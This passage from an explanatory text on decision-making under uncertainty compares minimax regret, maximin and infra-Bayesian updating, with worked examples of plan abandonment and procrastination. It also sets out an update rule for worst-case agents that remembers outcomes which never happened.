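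The regrets are the same in both games. The largest regret is 10 for preserving the plant and 90 for developing, so minimax regret selects preservation. Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum standard*, defends the standard on this basis. Palmini argues that minimax regret accounts for the losses from a wrong choice in either direction, and that it shifts the burden of argument from people who want to preserve a species to those who want to develop its habitat. The rule protects a species only if society does not give up too much by preserving it. In the invented example, minimax regret selects development once development is worth more than 50.

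So in this example, minimax regret is closer to the reversibility heuristic than maximin is. But preserving is also the choice with the smaller stake here. In the archive, where the stakes are more even, minimax regret puts the originals at risk.

### Abandoning a plan halfway

An agent that waits for a complete answer will have no trouble keeping to its plan, because all the rules lead to the same choice once only one reading is left. Problems can arise when the agent acts in several stages or learns only part of the answer.

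In the archive example with the conservation laboratory, the agent had four options and used minimax regret to choose leaving the papers alone, whose largest regret is 65. Suppose the laboratory's offer expires before the agent does anything else. If the agent now compares only the three remaining options, it scans carefully, as it would have done before the laboratory opened. It has abandoned its plan without learning anything about its goal, and its largest regret, measured against the original four options, is 70 instead of 65.

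Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show that this can produce procrastination. A student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. The following values are invented, but they fit the conditions in their example:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study both days | 26 | 0 | 20 |
| Play, then study | 10 | 10 | 16 |
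| Play both days | 4 | 20 | 22 |

She plans to play today and study tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, studying both days is no longer possible. If she drops that option from the comparison, the largest regret is 10 for studying and 6 for playing, so she plays again.

If she keeps the lost opportunity in the comparison, the regrets are still 16 and 22, and she studies. Halpern and Leung prove more generally that an agent that learns nothing new and always measures regret against the options it had at the start will never want to leave its plan.

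Another solution is to predict the change of mind. A student who knows that she won't study tomorrow crosses out the second plan and compares the other two. Studying both days has the lower regret, so she starts today. This avoids the surprise, but her largest regret is 20, and she could have limited it to 16 if she could trust herself.

Some philosophers and economists hold that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. On that view, the archive agent is right to ignore the laboratory once that option is gone, and the trouble arises because regret depends on which options are available. This is a reasonable complaint against minimax regret, but an agent that accepts it and keeps using minimax regret follows a plan that it would have rejected at the start.

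New information can cause reversals even if the menu stays fixed. In 1993 Epstein and Le Breton proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, only an agent that maximises expected value can avoid them. Halpern and Leung point out that minimax regret breaks one of those assumptions, which leaves room for exceptions. They find that reversals disappear if the agent's set of probability distributions is rectangular. Rectangularity is the counterpart, for beliefs, of the state-by-state property that made robust planning easier. Roughly, the set must contain every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for what the agent will observe with other members' probabilities given each observation.

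That has the same drawback as before. Suppose the agent will see the founder's letter, which is somewhat more likely to favour the right reading than the wrong one. The agent starts with two possible beliefs, one that Contents is certainly right and one that Originals is. To make the set rectangular, it has to add a belief on which the letter favours Contents exactly when Originals is right. The agent would then have to guard against this possibility, even though nobody thinks the letter works that way.

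### Keeping track of what each reading has already gained

Maximin agents can abandon their plans too. With nine similar rooms, a maximin archivist plans to scan one room carefully and leave the other eight alone, which is worth 350 under either reading. If she leaves eight rooms alone and then applies maximin to the last room by itself, she leaves it alone as well, because that is worth at least 35, while careful scanning could be worth only 30. Her guarantee for the whole archive then drops from 350 to 315.

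She can avoid this by keeping a running total for each reading. The eight rooms are worth 280 under Contents and 320 under Originals. The last room brings the totals to 350 and 350 if she scans it carefully, or 315 and 360 if she doesn't, so she keeps to the plan.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, extends this bookkeeping to things that might have happened but didn't. The theory is for agents whose world is too complex for them to describe exactly. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments instead of a single one, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy posted in 2020 under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, explains the problem with a coin.

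The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

- In the first, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" is clearly right when the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can compare two complete plans that differ only in what it says if the coin lands heads. The plan to say "heads" in that case averages 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The plan to say "tails" averages 0.5 and 0.75. The maximin plan is therefore to say "tails" however the coin lands, which guarantees an average of at least 0.5.

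Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two seem equally good. But if it then says "heads", its plan as a whole guarantees only 0.25. An agent that expected to reason this way would do better not to look at the coin, because saying "tails" without looking guarantees 0.5.

The solution is for the agent to remember what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. This adds 0.5 to the average in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The agent then makes the same comparison as before the toss and says "tails".

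Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the general rule. The agent stores each environment as a probability distribution μ over complete histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If g is the total reward of a history, the agent's policy is worth

λ × (average of g under μ) + b

When it makes an observation, let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. The agent then does three things:

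1. It removes the histories with L = 0 from μ.
2. It adds their contribution, λ × (average of (1 − L) × g under μ), to the offset b.
3. It rescales everything, which doesn't affect how the policies rank.

Ordinary Bayesian updating discards those histories along with their values. This makes no difference to an agent that averages over environments, but a worst-case agent needs those values to identify the environment in which its whole plan does worst. If each hypothesis contains only one environment and the agent has credences over the hypotheses, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

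The agent's choice can therefore depend on what it would have done in situations that never arose. If it had planned, by mistake, to say "heads" when the coin landed tails, the stored amounts would be 0 and 0.25, and it should now say "heads". An agent may also have good reason to trust its later judgement more than its earlier one, which would make keeping to the original plan less attractive.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first agent of this kind, for simple problems with a few outcomes and no changing state. It had better worst-case results than standard learning agents in an environment where it had no probabilities to go on. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study how hard learning is when the agent chooses repeatedly among many actions. The agent has to find out which hypothesis is true, while an opponent may choose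 any environment consistent with the true hypothesis in each round. They measure regret against the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, which is easier to reach than the best result in hindsight. For a class of problems in which average outcomes obey unknown linear equations, they give an efficient method whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard.

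All this work considers the worst case over environments, while the archive agent is uncertain about its goal. We can treat each reading of the goal as an environment, as in Cohen and Hutter's collection of models, and the update rule then works as it did for the nine rooms. But the learning results don't carry over so easily, because Kosoy and Pathak's agent knows its reward function and sees every outcome that the reward depends on, while the archive agent can't tell how well it has done.
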